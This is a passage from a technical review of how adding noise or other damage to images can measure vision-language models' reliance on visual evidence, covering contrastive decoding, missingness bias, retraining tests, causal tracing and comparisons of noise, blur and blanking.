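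For LLaVA-1.5-7B, VCD at step 500 increased that lead on only 41.6% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Tripling the strength of the contrast lowered accuracy further, to 63.3%. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD increased the lead on 60.8% of the questions, but accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.1%. InstructBLIP also lost accuracy at both sizes, so its earlier gain on POPE did not carry over to this test.

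Other contrasts did much better. AvisC obtains its second set of logits by keeping only the visual tokens that attract unusually high attention and setting the rest to zero. It increased the correct object's lead on 98.3% of the questions and raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B to 83.1%. These results count against the broad claim that contrastive decoding can't reduce hallucination, but they don't show that it works with a noised image.

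### Cost, coherence and later uses

VCD also takes about twice as long, since the model must process two images. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *ClearSight*, timed LLaVA-1.5-7B at 0.141 seconds per question on the ScienceQA benchmark without VCD and 0.293 seconds with it. The time to caption a picture from the NoCaps benchmark rose from 0.456 to 1.086 seconds. The extra time is a drawback for a chatbot but not for a noise test, which needs both runs anyway.

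They also object that subtracting the language prior damages the writing, because the prior supplies grammar and common sense. They report a 5% fall on ScienceQA, but for NoCaps captions they give a fall of about 19% in one place and 45% in another. *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, by the same researchers, reports a drop of only 3% on NoCaps, from 83.8 to 81.2 under greedy decoding. Quality probably does fall, but it is unclear by how much.

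Several later methods keep the subtraction but replace the noised image. *YARD* (2026) builds the degraded version inside the language model, arguing that damage to the input is only indirectly related to how the model connects words to the picture. *Look Clearly Before Answering* (2026) estimates the language prior from the model's earliest layer, before text and image have mixed much, and adjusts the contrast according to how much that estimate differs from the normal output.

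*NoLan* (2026), another method for suppressing language priors, follows the experimental setup of Leng and colleagues and also uses direct sampling as its ordinary decoding baseline. Part of any gain over that baseline could come from sampling less randomly.

Chung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MAD*, come closest to treating the contrast as a measurement. In models that take both video and sound, they interpret the gap between clean and degraded logits as a sign of how much the output depends on each. The model first classifies a question as needing video, sound or both, and the probabilities of those three answers set the strength of each contrast. This improved two models by 7.8% and 8.7% on a benchmark of hallucinations that cross between video and sound.

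However, the logit gap for a single word is not a sound measure of dependence, because adding the same number to every logit for one of the two images changes every gap but leaves the probabilities the same. *CONCOR* reports that on the questions AvisC corrected, the gap was 17.44 for the correct object and 16.16 for its strongest rival. Either gap alone suggests that the output depends heavily on the image, but the contrast changed the log-odds between the two objects by only 1.28. A study of dependence should therefore compare the gaps for different words or use a measure based on probabilities.

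### A good measure need not improve the answers

A noised image that works well for measuring dependence may not improve decoding. A noise test works best when the noise removes the evidence and changes nothing else. Suppose the noise does this perfectly, and the model, which has no prior preference between two answers, assigns them equal probability. Then $m' = 0$, and VCD multiplies the clean margin by $1+\alpha$. The leading answer stays the same, so greedy decoding does not improve, even though the noise test has measured dependence correctly.

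With sampling, the same useless second image would raise accuracy. At $\alpha = 1$, the probability of a correct answer would rise from 0.70 to $0.49/(0.49+0.09) = 0.84$. Subtracting equal logits makes the model's choices less random, which helps when the more likely answer tends to be right. VCD can therefore improve accuracy under sampling without the cutoff, a shift towards "yes", or any information from the noised image.

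Under greedy decoding with $\alpha = 1$, VCD reverses a choice between two answers only if the noised image favours the leading answer by more than twice the clean margin. The banana example meets this condition, with a margin for "yellow" of 0.20 on the clean image and 2.20 on the noised one. Gains from genuine corrections therefore come only from cases where noise makes the model much more confident of a wrong answer. They provide little evidence about the many questions where noise only weakens a right answer.

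For these reasons, VCD's benchmark gains are poor evidence that noise isolates the language prior, and its failures don't rule out noise as a measure of visual dependence. The outputs from the noised images are more informative. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 76.7% of the random-object questions correctly from noised MSCOCO pictures. Knowing which objects are common may explain some of that, but a score so far above 50% suggests that many objects were still visible. Yin and colleagues also give an example in which the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clean picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased. It seems to have gradually stopped detecting the fruit, with no sign of switching to a typical number.

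*CONCOR*'s multiple-choice test shows that weak noise can be misleading. A picture counts as correct if the model chooses the right object in at least three of the five orders. LLaVA-1.5-7B was correct on 71.1% of the clean pictures, compared with about 6% for random guessing, so its answers must have depended heavily on the image. Yet on most questions, noise at step 500 did not reduce the correct object's lead. A researcher who looked only at the change in log-odds would have concluded that the answers barely depended on the image. The most likely explanation is that the objects were still recognisable, in which case premise 1 failed.

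## What noise does besides removing evidence

If noise changes a model's answer, we can conclude that the answer depended on the evidence only if premise 2 holds, meaning that the noise changed nothing else that affects the output. This premise can fail because noise can do more than remove evidence. It may leave the evidence present but unreliable, like a price on a smudged receipt. It may also make the picture off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data, and the model may then give a strange answer even if the evidence is still visible.

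When a model's answer changes because noise removed the evidence or made it unreliable, the change is compatible with the answer depending on the image. A change that occurs because the noisy image is unlike the model's training data is not compatible with dependence, since any unfamiliar damage might have changed the answer. All three causes can produce the same output, which makes them hard to tell apart.

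### A hard case for each effect

Even if noise removes all the evidence, the model may not fall back on its language prior. Suppose noise hides the only chair in a photograph of an office but leaves the desk and walls recognisable. The picture now looks like an office without a chair, so a model that reads it well should answer "no" when asked whether there is one. With no picture at all, the same model might answer "yes", because offices usually have chairs. Its "yes" for the original photograph did depend on the chair, but its "no" is based on the noised picture and reveals little about the prior.

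Unreliable evidence can make a model that uses the image perfectly look as if it had ignored it. At the last step of the linear schedule, the colour of a large black banana still has a detectability $d'$ of about 1.4. Suppose 95% of bananas are yellow and the rest are black. An ideal observer would answer "black" only if the evidence in the image favoured black by more than 19 to 1, which happens for about 8% of noised copies of a black banana. It would answer "yellow" for the other 92%, even though it uses all the remaining colour information. A model may also answer "unknown" if allowed.

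*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) gives an example of an off-distribution effect. An image classifier correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor". When the researchers blacked out parts of the scan that didn't matter for the diagnosis, the label changed to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. Hiding the tumour could have produced the same label, but the researchers knew where the tumour was and could see that the mask had missed it. Noise over a whole picture doesn't allow this check, because it leaves no region untouched.

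### Weaker evidence or less weight on the image

When a model stops following a damaged picture, it may be giving less weight to vision, or it may be giving the same weight to weaker evidence. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They gave four open-weight VLMs 2,765 questions, each with an image and a short passage that supported different answers, such as an image of a blue sky and a passage describing it as grey. They blurred the images at six levels, replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in the passages with random ones, also at six levels, and tested all 36 combinations.

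Their outcome measure, $s$, is the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's answer, with each answer's log-probability averaged over its tokens. They measured it with both sources present, with each source alone, and with only the question. The question-only value is the prior, $\pi_0$. Subtracting it from the passage-only and image-only values gives the evidence from text, $e_T$, and from vision, $e_V$. They then fitted

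$$s = \beta_T\,e_T + \beta_V\,e_V + \pi_0$$

The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are fixed for each model and dataset, while $e_T$ and $e_V$ vary with the question and with how degraded the inputs are. Both weights equal 1 for an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule and treats text and image as independent evidence.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on conditions with at most one damaged source, then predicted $s$ for new questions with both sources damaged. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in $s$ that each rule predicted, averaged over three datasets. For the last column, they applied the weights from the blur experiment to other kinds of damage.

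| Model | Follow the more confident source | Both weights set to 1 | Fitted weights | Fitted weights, new damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.800 | 0.785 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.683 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.860 | 0.832 |

The formula predicts three of the models well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 to 0.86, and Gemma3 less well, at 0.69. A rule that follows only the more confident source predicts much worse, so the models seem to blend the two sources instead of switching between them. Allowing the effect of one source to depend on the strength of the other raises $R^2$ by at most 0.001.

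The new damage consisted of blacking out random pixels and rewriting the passages to support their answers less and less. The old weights predicted these results almost as well as newly fitted ones, with an $R^2$ at most 0.021 lower. Barua and colleagues did not test Gaussian noise on images. The formula transferred from blur to blacked-out pixels, so it would plausibly work for noise too, but noise might still affect the models differently.

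In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, an answer can change while the weights on text and vision stay the same. On clean questions from the VQAv2 dataset, the model's average evidence was 6.1 from text and −3.0 from vision (negative because it favours the image's answer), with a prior of −0.15. The fitted weights were 0.43 for text and 0.76 for vision. Together these give log-odds of about 0.2, or a 55% probability for the passage's answer. If blur halved the visual evidence, the log-odds would rise to about 1.3 and the probability to 79%. The model would follow the passage much more often, even though the weight on vision would still be larger.

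The same reasoning applies to the claim that noise makes a model rely more on its language prior. In this formula, the prior always has a weight of 1, so it determines more answers under noise only because there is less evidence against it.

The formula could predict the combined answer well even if blur had off-distribution effects. Barua and colleagues calculated $e_V$ by running the model on the same blurred image without the passage, so $e_V$ would already include those effects. The good fit suggests that models don't discount a damaged image further when text is also available, but it doesn't establish that the damage only removed evidence.

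A second study, *Which Source Wins?* (Ghosh, Gupta and Wang, 2026), used damage closer to that of a noise test. It added both blur and pixel noise to images, and deleted or replaced characters in text. In one task, the image and the text contained different arithmetic problems, and five of six open-weight models shifted more strongly away from damaged text than from damaged images. In another task, a chart and a written report disagreed, and all six models shifted more strongly away from a damaged chart than from a damaged report.

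The two kinds of damage may not have been equally severe, so Ghosh and colleagues also divided the shift by the accuracy the model lost when it had only the damaged source. The reversal between tasks remained, so a model's response to a damaged image on one task is a poor guide to its response on another. The adjustment is imperfect, though, because accuracy can stay the same while log-odds fall sharply, and because lost accuracy includes any confusion caused by unfamiliar damage.

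### The argument for retraining

Researchers who study image classifiers have dealt with off-distribution effects for years. A common way to check a map of "important" pixels is to remove those pixels and see how far accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that accuracy might fall only because the classifier had never seen pictures with so many pixels missing. They proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), which involves removing the pixels from the training pictures as well, training a classifier from scratch, and measuring the new classifier's accuracy.

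They demonstrated the problem by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. The classifier, a ResNet-50, was 76.68% accurate on clean pictures and 0.5% accurate on the damaged ones, where guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. New classifiers trained on damaged pictures reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore contained enough information to identify most of the objects, but the original classifier failed to use it.

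They also tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They removed the uninformative features first. Without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the uninformative features look important. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

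These results mean that a large fall in accuracy under noise can be almost entirely an off-distribution effect. But retraining can't simply replace the original test, because it produces a different model. Suppose a classifier recognises stop signs only by their lettering. If noise removes the lettering, a retrained classifier can learn to use the red octagon instead and remain accurate. A researcher who looked only at the retrained classifier would wrongly conclude that the original didn't depend on the lettering. Retraining shows what information the damaged images still contain, which bears on premise 1, but it doesn't show which part of that information the original model used.

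Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with retraining. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, they showed that the shape of the removed region can reveal the answer. For example, if a classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and the object is always blacked out, retraining can teach it to report where the black area is. They proposed a noisy fill-in that makes the removed region harder to recognise. With this fill-in, skipping the retraining made no significant difference to their results and saved up to 99% of the computation. Noise confined to one object can also reveal the object's position through its outline, but noise over a whole picture has no such outline.

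The arrangement of the removed pixels also matters. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of each picture in a set of bird photographs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 61.95% when they removed scattered random pixels and 5.33% when they removed a single random rectangle. Scattered gaps leave neighbouring pixels that carry much of the same information. The 63.53% that Hooker and colleagues report therefore depends on the removed pixels being scattered, and isn't evidence that 90% of any picture is redundant.

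Song and colleagues also found that smoothing a map of important pixels usually improved its ROAR score, because the removed areas became more compact. Smoothing can't add information about the classifier, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful map. Rong and colleagues' method had the same weakness, with Gaussian smoothing improving the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

### Missingness bias

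An off-distribution input can push a model towards particular answers, which is more misleading than a general loss of accuracy. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches of ImageNet pictures. As they removed more patches, the predictions of a ResNet-50 concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", an effect they call missingness bias. A picture covered in black squares looks somewhat like a crossword, so the classifier seems to have treated the damage as part of the scene.

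The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. By the time a quarter of the picture was gone, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones. A researcher who measured dependence by how much the predictions changed would have concluded that the classifier depended on almost every part of the picture.

They compared this with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. They deleted the tokens for the missing patches instead of painting the patches black, so the network received fewer patches and no artificial ones. The transformer usually kept its original prediction even with large parts of the picture missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class tended to be related to the old one. Training the ResNet on pictures with half of the patches missing also greatly reduced the bias.

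These experiments don't establish how strong missingness bias is in a noised VLM. It may be weaker, because the sharp edges of black squares are probably more misleading than uniform grain, and a VLM doesn't have to choose from a fixed list that includes "crossword puzzle". But a yes-or-no question also forces a choice, and noise could push the model towards one answer regardless of the picture.

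Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often each answer occurs with damaged and with clean inputs:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{answer frequencies, damaged}\;\|\;\text{answer frequencies, clean}\big)$$

Researchers have reduced missingness bias without retraining the model by applying a linear function to its output scores. They fit this function so that the corrected answer to a damaged input matches the model's answer to the clean one. The method worked on medical images, text and tables, and often reduced the bias more than retraining did. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs rather than a deep fault in the model.

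This correction would be risky in a noise test, because it assumes that removing evidence should leave the overall mix of answers unchanged. Suppose half of a set of photographs contain chairs, and noise hides most of the chairs. The share of "yes" answers should then fall. Under the formula above, that fall counts as bias, and the correction pushes the model back towards "yes". This could cancel some of the dependence that the researcher wants to measure.

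In experiments by Yin and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" less often when the pictures were noised. The noise may have hidden objects, or the model may tend to answer "no" to any grainy picture. Questions whose correct answer is "no" don't separate these explanations, because both predict "no". A reworded question, such as "Is the room free of chairs?", is more useful. A model that can't detect the chairs should answer "yes" more often, while a model that answers "no" to grainy pictures should still answer "no".

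### Noise inside language models

The same problem arises when researchers add noise to words. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is meant to find which parts of a language model supply a fact. The researcher first runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal activations. The researcher then runs it again with strong Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject (the lists of numbers that represent "The Eiffel Tower"), so that the model no longer answers "Paris". In a third run, the researcher keeps the noise but restores one component's saved activation. If the model answers "Paris" again, that component probably carries the relevant information.

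The method assumes that noise removes the subject and otherwise leaves the model working normally. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this by replacing a subject such as "The Eiffel Tower" with a real alternative such as "The Colosseum" instead of adding noise. This also removes the original subject, but the prompt remains an ordinary sentence. For factual questions in the language model GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as with real words, which made the middle layers look much more important.

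Noise does not always exaggerate a component's importance. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, real words produced the sharper peak. Noise and real words also identified different components when GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. With noise on the second "John", all three measures of importance gave a negative score to a component known to help with the task, though one did so less strongly.

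To find the reason, Zhang and Nanda measured attention in the components that copy the answer. In the clean sentences, these components gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. With noise, they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Zhang and Nanda take this as a sign that noise disrupts the mechanism. This is weak evidence, because if noise makes the second name unreadable, the model has no information about which name was repeated, and dividing attention between the two would be reasonable even if the mechanism were intact.

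The restoration experiment is more convincing. It restored the clean activations of the components that normally steer the copying components away from the repeated name. After a swap of real words, this fully restored the model's preference for "Mary" (1.04 on a scale where 1 is the clean value). After noise, the preference recovered only to 0.49. If noise had removed only the information about which name was repeated, putting that information back should have worked about as well as it did after the swap. Some other disturbance was probably still reaching the copying components.

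Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and they tested only language models of up to 6 billion parameters. Noise on word embeddings is also more artificial than noise on pixels, since real photographs can be grainy and ordinary text has no equivalent. Still, a VLM's visual tokens enter its language model in the same format as word embeddings, so a researcher who adds noise to those tokens instead of the pixels should expect similar side effects.

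### Small perturbations that change answers

A model's output can change even when the image loses no meaningful evidence. In *Poison as Cure*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reduce hallucination using perturbations, small patterns of pixel changes that are usually chosen to make a model fail. They look for a perturbation that brings the model's answer closer to its free description of the picture and further from its description of a copy noised by forward diffusion. On POPE, this raised the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of eight VLMs by 0.42 to 2.09 points.

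The gains are small, and tuning may account for part of them, because Zhang and colleagues chose some settings separately for each model. More answers changed than the gains indicate, because a new error cancels a correction. But missing evidence can't explain the changes, since the perturbed picture looks practically the same as the original.

Such a perturbation removes little of the image. For example, one that shifts every colour value by two levels on the 0 to 255 scale has about a thousandth of the variance of a photograph whose values have a standard deviation of 64. This corresponds to a signal fraction of 0.999.

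Gaussian noise of the same strength would normally have much less effect, because its direction is random. A colour image of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 values. A crafted perturbation that shifts each value by 2 levels moves the image $2\sqrt{338{,}688}$, or about 1,160 levels, in the harmful direction. Random noise mostly cancels out along any one direction, so its typical push equals its standard deviation for a single value. Even at an SNR of 1, where that standard deviation is 64, the noise pushes the image only about one eighteenth as far in the harmful direction. So although crafted perturbations can change answers, it doesn't follow that random noise often changes them in this way.

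Random noise isn't necessarily harmless either. Zhang and colleagues estimate the direction of each change from only ten random patterns, a tiny sample of the possible directions. If that is enough to alter answers, some models must be quite sensitive to faint, nearly random patterns. This fits the finding in *PRPO* that noise too faint to affect what a picture showed still shifted many of a model's predictions.

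### Possible remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to use a model that has learned to handle noise. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained VLMs with some of their visual tokens masked or blended with Gaussian noise. They also trained the language model to reconstruct the clean features of the damaged patches. These models kept more of their accuracy than ordinary ones when the test images contained noise, blur, simulated weather or digital damage.

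If such a model still answers correctly at a noise level where the original fails, the evidence was probably still in the picture. But using it to measure how much the original model depends on the image assumes, as ROAR does, that both models rely on the same evidence. It also assumes that training on noised tokens prepares a model for noised pixels. Parikh and colleagues left the vision encoder unchanged, so it was still not adapted to noisy pictures. A model that has learned to reconstruct hidden patches from their surroundings may also answer correctly by guessing what the noise concealed.

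Matched controls leave the model unchanged. The researcher asks two questions about the same noised picture, one about a detail the noise should remove and one about something that should remain visible. For a street scene, the first question might be about the number on a distant bus and the second about whether it is day or night. If noise lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 2.5 for the first question and 0.8 for the second, the researcher can attribute the difference of 1.7 to the loss of the number.

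That subtraction assumes that the side effects of noise are equally large for both questions and add to the effect of lost evidence. Either assumption may be false. Unfamiliar texture may affect answers about small print more than answers about daylight, and some of the 0.8 may be a real loss of evidence about the time of day. Controls are most convincing when the two questions have the same format, similar confidence on the clean image and the same kind of answer. If the control answer also collapses, the researcher has good reason to suspect a general failure of the model.

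A third possibility is to denoise the picture before showing it to the VLM, as the *DiffCAP* defence does. The VLM then receives a picture that looks like an ordinary photograph, which should reduce off-distribution effects. But a diffusion model also adds new details to complete a plausible picture, so it is wrong to assume that the denoiser restores only what survived the noise. In the experiments by Sclocchi and colleagues, denoising turned a noised image of a leopard into an image of a wolf.

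A denoiser trained mostly on yellow bananas might restore the black banana as yellow. The VLM would then correctly answer "yellow" for the restored picture, but the researcher would attribute the answer to the VLM's language prior instead of the denoiser's image prior. Generating several restorations from each noised picture would help expose this error. If the banana is black in some restorations and yellow in others, the noise has left the colour uncertain, and the researcher can check whether the VLM's answer matches the colour in each one.

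## Noise compared with blank, blurred, masked and edited images

Instead of adding noise, a researcher can leave the picture out, black it out, blur it, cover parts of it or edit a single object. These methods have different side effects from noise, so if an answer changes under both noise and blur, the grain that noise adds is less likely to be the cause. The methods also remove different evidence, so two of them can give different results without either being faulty.

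| Method | What it removes | What it adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | Everything, including the visual tokens | An input without the usual visual part | What does the model answer from the text alone? |
| Black or grey image | Everything in the picture | A picture of nothing | What does the model answer about an empty picture? |
| Pure noise with matched colour statistics | Everything except average colour and contrast | Heavy grain | Does the output depend on anything beyond those averages? |
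| Partial noise | Small and faint details first | Grain | How much signal does the answer need? |
| Blur or downsampling | Fine detail | An out-of-focus or blocky look | Does the answer need fine detail? |
| Patch masking | Whatever the patches cover | Squares with sharp edges | How much of the picture's area does the answer need? |
| Inpainting | One object or region | Invented content | What would the answer be if the object had not been there? |
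| Wrong image | Everything in the original | Evidence about another scene | Does the answer follow the picture? |
| Object swap | One object | A different object | Does the answer follow the object or its surroundings? |

Blur and noise both destroy fine detail first. A high-contrast pattern survives more noise than a faint one of the same width, but blur weakens both by the same factor. Blur also adds nothing random. In exact arithmetic, software could reverse a Gaussian blur completely, and the loss becomes permanent only when pixel values are rounded.

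A wrong image has the advantage of being an ordinary photograph, but its content can also influence the answer. If a yellow banana replaces the black banana, the answer "yellow" may come from the new picture and not from the language prior. Averaging the model's output over many photographs that suit the question largely solves this problem. That average is the $\bar p$ in the earlier formula for KL divergence, so comparing with it avoids the extra term for confusion that a noised or missing image adds.

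### Seven models with noised and blacked-out pictures

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, compared adding noise with blacking out part or all of the image on seven open-weight models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used 300 questions from POPE, about 2,370 from MME, and about 1,150 from A-OKVQA, whose multiple-choice questions need some general knowledge. In the 50% black condition they covered the top half of the image, and in the 75% condition they also covered the bottom-left quarter. Their "no image" condition used an all-black image because some of the models don't accept a question without an image.

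The noise results appear in their main table under the heading "Blur", but the method involves no blurring. It is the blend

$$\tilde I = (1-p)\,I + p\,N$$

where $I$ is the image, $N$ is random noise and $p$ is 0.5 or 0.75. If the noise has the same variance as the image, $p = 0.75$ gives an SNR of 1/9, so the image supplies a tenth of the variance and not a quarter. The true figure may be quite different, because Lan and colleagues don't state the variance of $N$ and they added the noise before each model's own resizing.

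The table gives accuracy on POPE for each model, then the average of the seven models on each benchmark.

| | Clean | All black | 50% black | 75% black | 50% noise | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
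| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| **Average, POPE** | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| **Average, A-OKVQA** | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| **Average, MME** | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Lan and colleagues argue that benchmark scores overstate how much models rely on fine visual evidence, because severe damage to the images reduced accuracy less than they expected. They expected a model that depended on such evidence to lose accuracy in proportion to the damage. But there is no good reason to expect that, since even a model that relied entirely on the picture could produce similar scores. Blacking out the top half of a photograph leaves a chair in the bottom half visible, and a large object can remain easy to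 detect when only a tenth of the variance comes from the image.

POPE accuracy also understates how much the models missed, since half of the questions are about absent objects. In a second run, which allowed the answer "unknown", LLaVA-1.5 at 75% noise still answered correctly for 94% of absent objects but only 53% of present ones. Nearly all of its loss in accuracy came from present objects it no longer reported. This looks more like a failure to detect objects than guessing from a language prior, which would also have produced more false "yes" answers.

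The all-black scores are a more useful reference point than zero. With 75% of the picture black, the models kept on average 61% of their advantage over their all-black scores on POPE, 56% on A-OKVQA and 65% on MME. With 75% noise, they kept 35%, 56% and 72% respectively. Blackout was about equally damaging on the three benchmarks, while the effect of noise varied widely.

Lan and colleagues describe the scores on all-black images as close to chance, which is true of POPE and MME but not of A-OKVQA. A-OKVQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 0.25, but the models scored between 0.38 and 0.51. This suggests that the text alone was enough to answer many of the questions.

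### Empty pictures and unreadable ones

Most models weren't guessing at random on all-black POPE pictures, although a score of 0.50 is what random guessing would produce. In the run that allowed "unknown" as an answer, four of the seven models answered "no" to every question, and InternVL3 and Molmo almost never answered "yes". A black picture contains no chair, so "no" is the correct answer to a question about one and reveals little about the model's prior.

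In the same run, two of the larger models often answered "unknown" at 75% noise, Gemma-3-12B to 78% of the questions and Qwen3-VL-32B to 81%. Neither ever gave that answer with the all-black picture. They seem to have treated the black picture as empty and the noised one as unreadable. The other five models answered "unknown" for at most 16% of the noised pictures, which supports Lan and colleagues' view that most models rarely express uncertainty when evidence is poor.

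Qwen3-VL-32B used the "unknown" option sensibly. It gave a definite answer on 19% of the noised pictures and was right about 80% of the time on those, compared with 60% over all the questions when it had to say "yes" or "no". Gemma's definite answers were all "yes", and about 60% of them were right. These two models also had the lowest forced-choice scores under heavy noise. Those scores partly reflect how a model guesses when it can't make out the picture, because it can't answer "unknown".

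Models differ even more when they describe pictures freely. Lan and colleagues used AMBER, a benchmark that compares descriptions with a list of what each picture contains. Given an all-black picture, Gemma hallucinated in 99.9% of its descriptions, Qwen3-VL-32B in 5.1%, and InternVL3 and Molmo in none. The last two also mentioned none of the listed objects, so they may just have said that the picture was black. With 75% noise, 27% to 48% of each model's descriptions contained a hallucination. These rates were nearly the same as with clean pictures, and slightly lower for four of the seven models.

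The 2024 paper *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding* also tested models with no image at all. In this condition, InstructBLIP mostly gave answers to POPE questions that were neither "yes" nor "no", whereas LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL still gave valid answers. For InstructBLIP, this test would therefore mostly measure a failure to follow the question format rather than the model's language prior.

In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) replaced the picture with a blank (all-zero) image and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell, averaged over the steps of a written solution. On questions about charts, the average fall was 0.06 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.97 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This means the chart made the correct answer about 1.06 times as likely for the smaller model and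 2.6 times as likely for the larger one.

Sinha and colleagues take low scores as a sign that a model relies on textual priors. But they kept the written solution fixed, and a solution to a chart problem often states the numbers from the chart. The smaller model's score of 0.06 therefore doesn't mean that it could have answered without the chart's contents. "All-zero image" is also ambiguous, because the colour of a zero pixel depends on the pixel scale.

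### Noise with the picture's own colours

Pure noise avoids some of the problems of a black picture. In *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated noise separately for each photograph, drawing every pixel value from a Gaussian with the mean and standard deviation of the photograph's corresponding colour channel. The model received the same number of visual tokens in the same positions as it would from the photograph, and the noise had about the same overall colour and contrast but contained no objects.

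This comes close to guaranteeing premise 1, because the only information the noise retains about the photograph is six numbers, the mean and standard deviation of each of its three channels. Those numbers can still matter for some questions. A dark average might show that a street scene was photographed at night, and a banana that fills the frame would largely determine the average colour. Du and colleagues don't assume that their noise removes every usable signal.

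They used matched noise as a control to study how models process questions in languages other than English. In the early layers of many models, the internal representations of such text move towards those of English, and the researchers wanted to know whether the image affects this shift. For six models, they measured the share of text tokens whose representations corresponded to English words, averaged over the first ten layers. Replacing the photograph with the noise changed that share by at most about one percentage point.

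The noise contained almost nothing of the photograph, so recognisable remnants of the image can't explain this result. Doubt remains about premise 3. The reported changes average positive and negative differences, so the picture could push individual tokens in opposite directions without changing the average much. Matched noise also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs, since pure grain is probably even less like the training data than a lightly noised photograph.

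### Where noise, blur and blanking agree

*Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* compared noise with downsampling on three models from 2023. Downsampling shrank each side of the picture by a factor of 32 and then enlarged it again, which reduces a 640 × 480 photograph to the information in 20 × 15 pixels. The two methods produced similar spreads of output entropy on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL but behaved differently on InstructBLIP. The paper suggests this is because InstructBLIP uses a separate transformer to select visual information relevant to the question.

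Noise and downsampling produce similar average entropy, but they can affect different questions. The paper also used each kind of damaged picture for contrastive decoding and recorded which wrong answers became right. Noise and downsampling had more of these corrections in common than most other pairs of methods, but the overlap was still low on InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

Huang and colleagues also compared four kinds of image damage for computing the dependence scores in their training method. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks after training.

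| Damage used to score dependence | Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Patch masking | Each 14 × 14 patch black with probability 0.5 | 57.5% |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation of 189 on the 0–255 scale | 56.5% |
| Gaussian blur | Radius of 6 | 56.4% |
| Grey canvas | Whole picture grey | 56.4% |
| No dependence scores | — | 55.0% |

The scores seem to identify useful tokens. In a related experiment without the method's other component, training on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores gave 57.1%, compared with 54.8% for a random 40%. But noise, blur and the grey canvas gave nearly the same results, even though the canvas removes the whole picture and blur keeps its layout.

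One likely reason for the tie is that selecting the top 40% of tokens depends mainly on the order of their scores. A grey canvas could produce much larger KL values than blur and still put the same tokens in the top 40%. The tie therefore doesn't show that the methods would measure the same amount of dependence.

Huang and colleagues suggest that patch masking did best because it matches the way the encoder divides an image and forces the model to reason from partial evidence. Its lead of about one point is too small to establish this. Sampling five responses per question instead of eight lowered accuracy by the same amount, and more than a quarter of the lead over noise came from a single geometry benchmark.

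### Equal percentages are not equal damage

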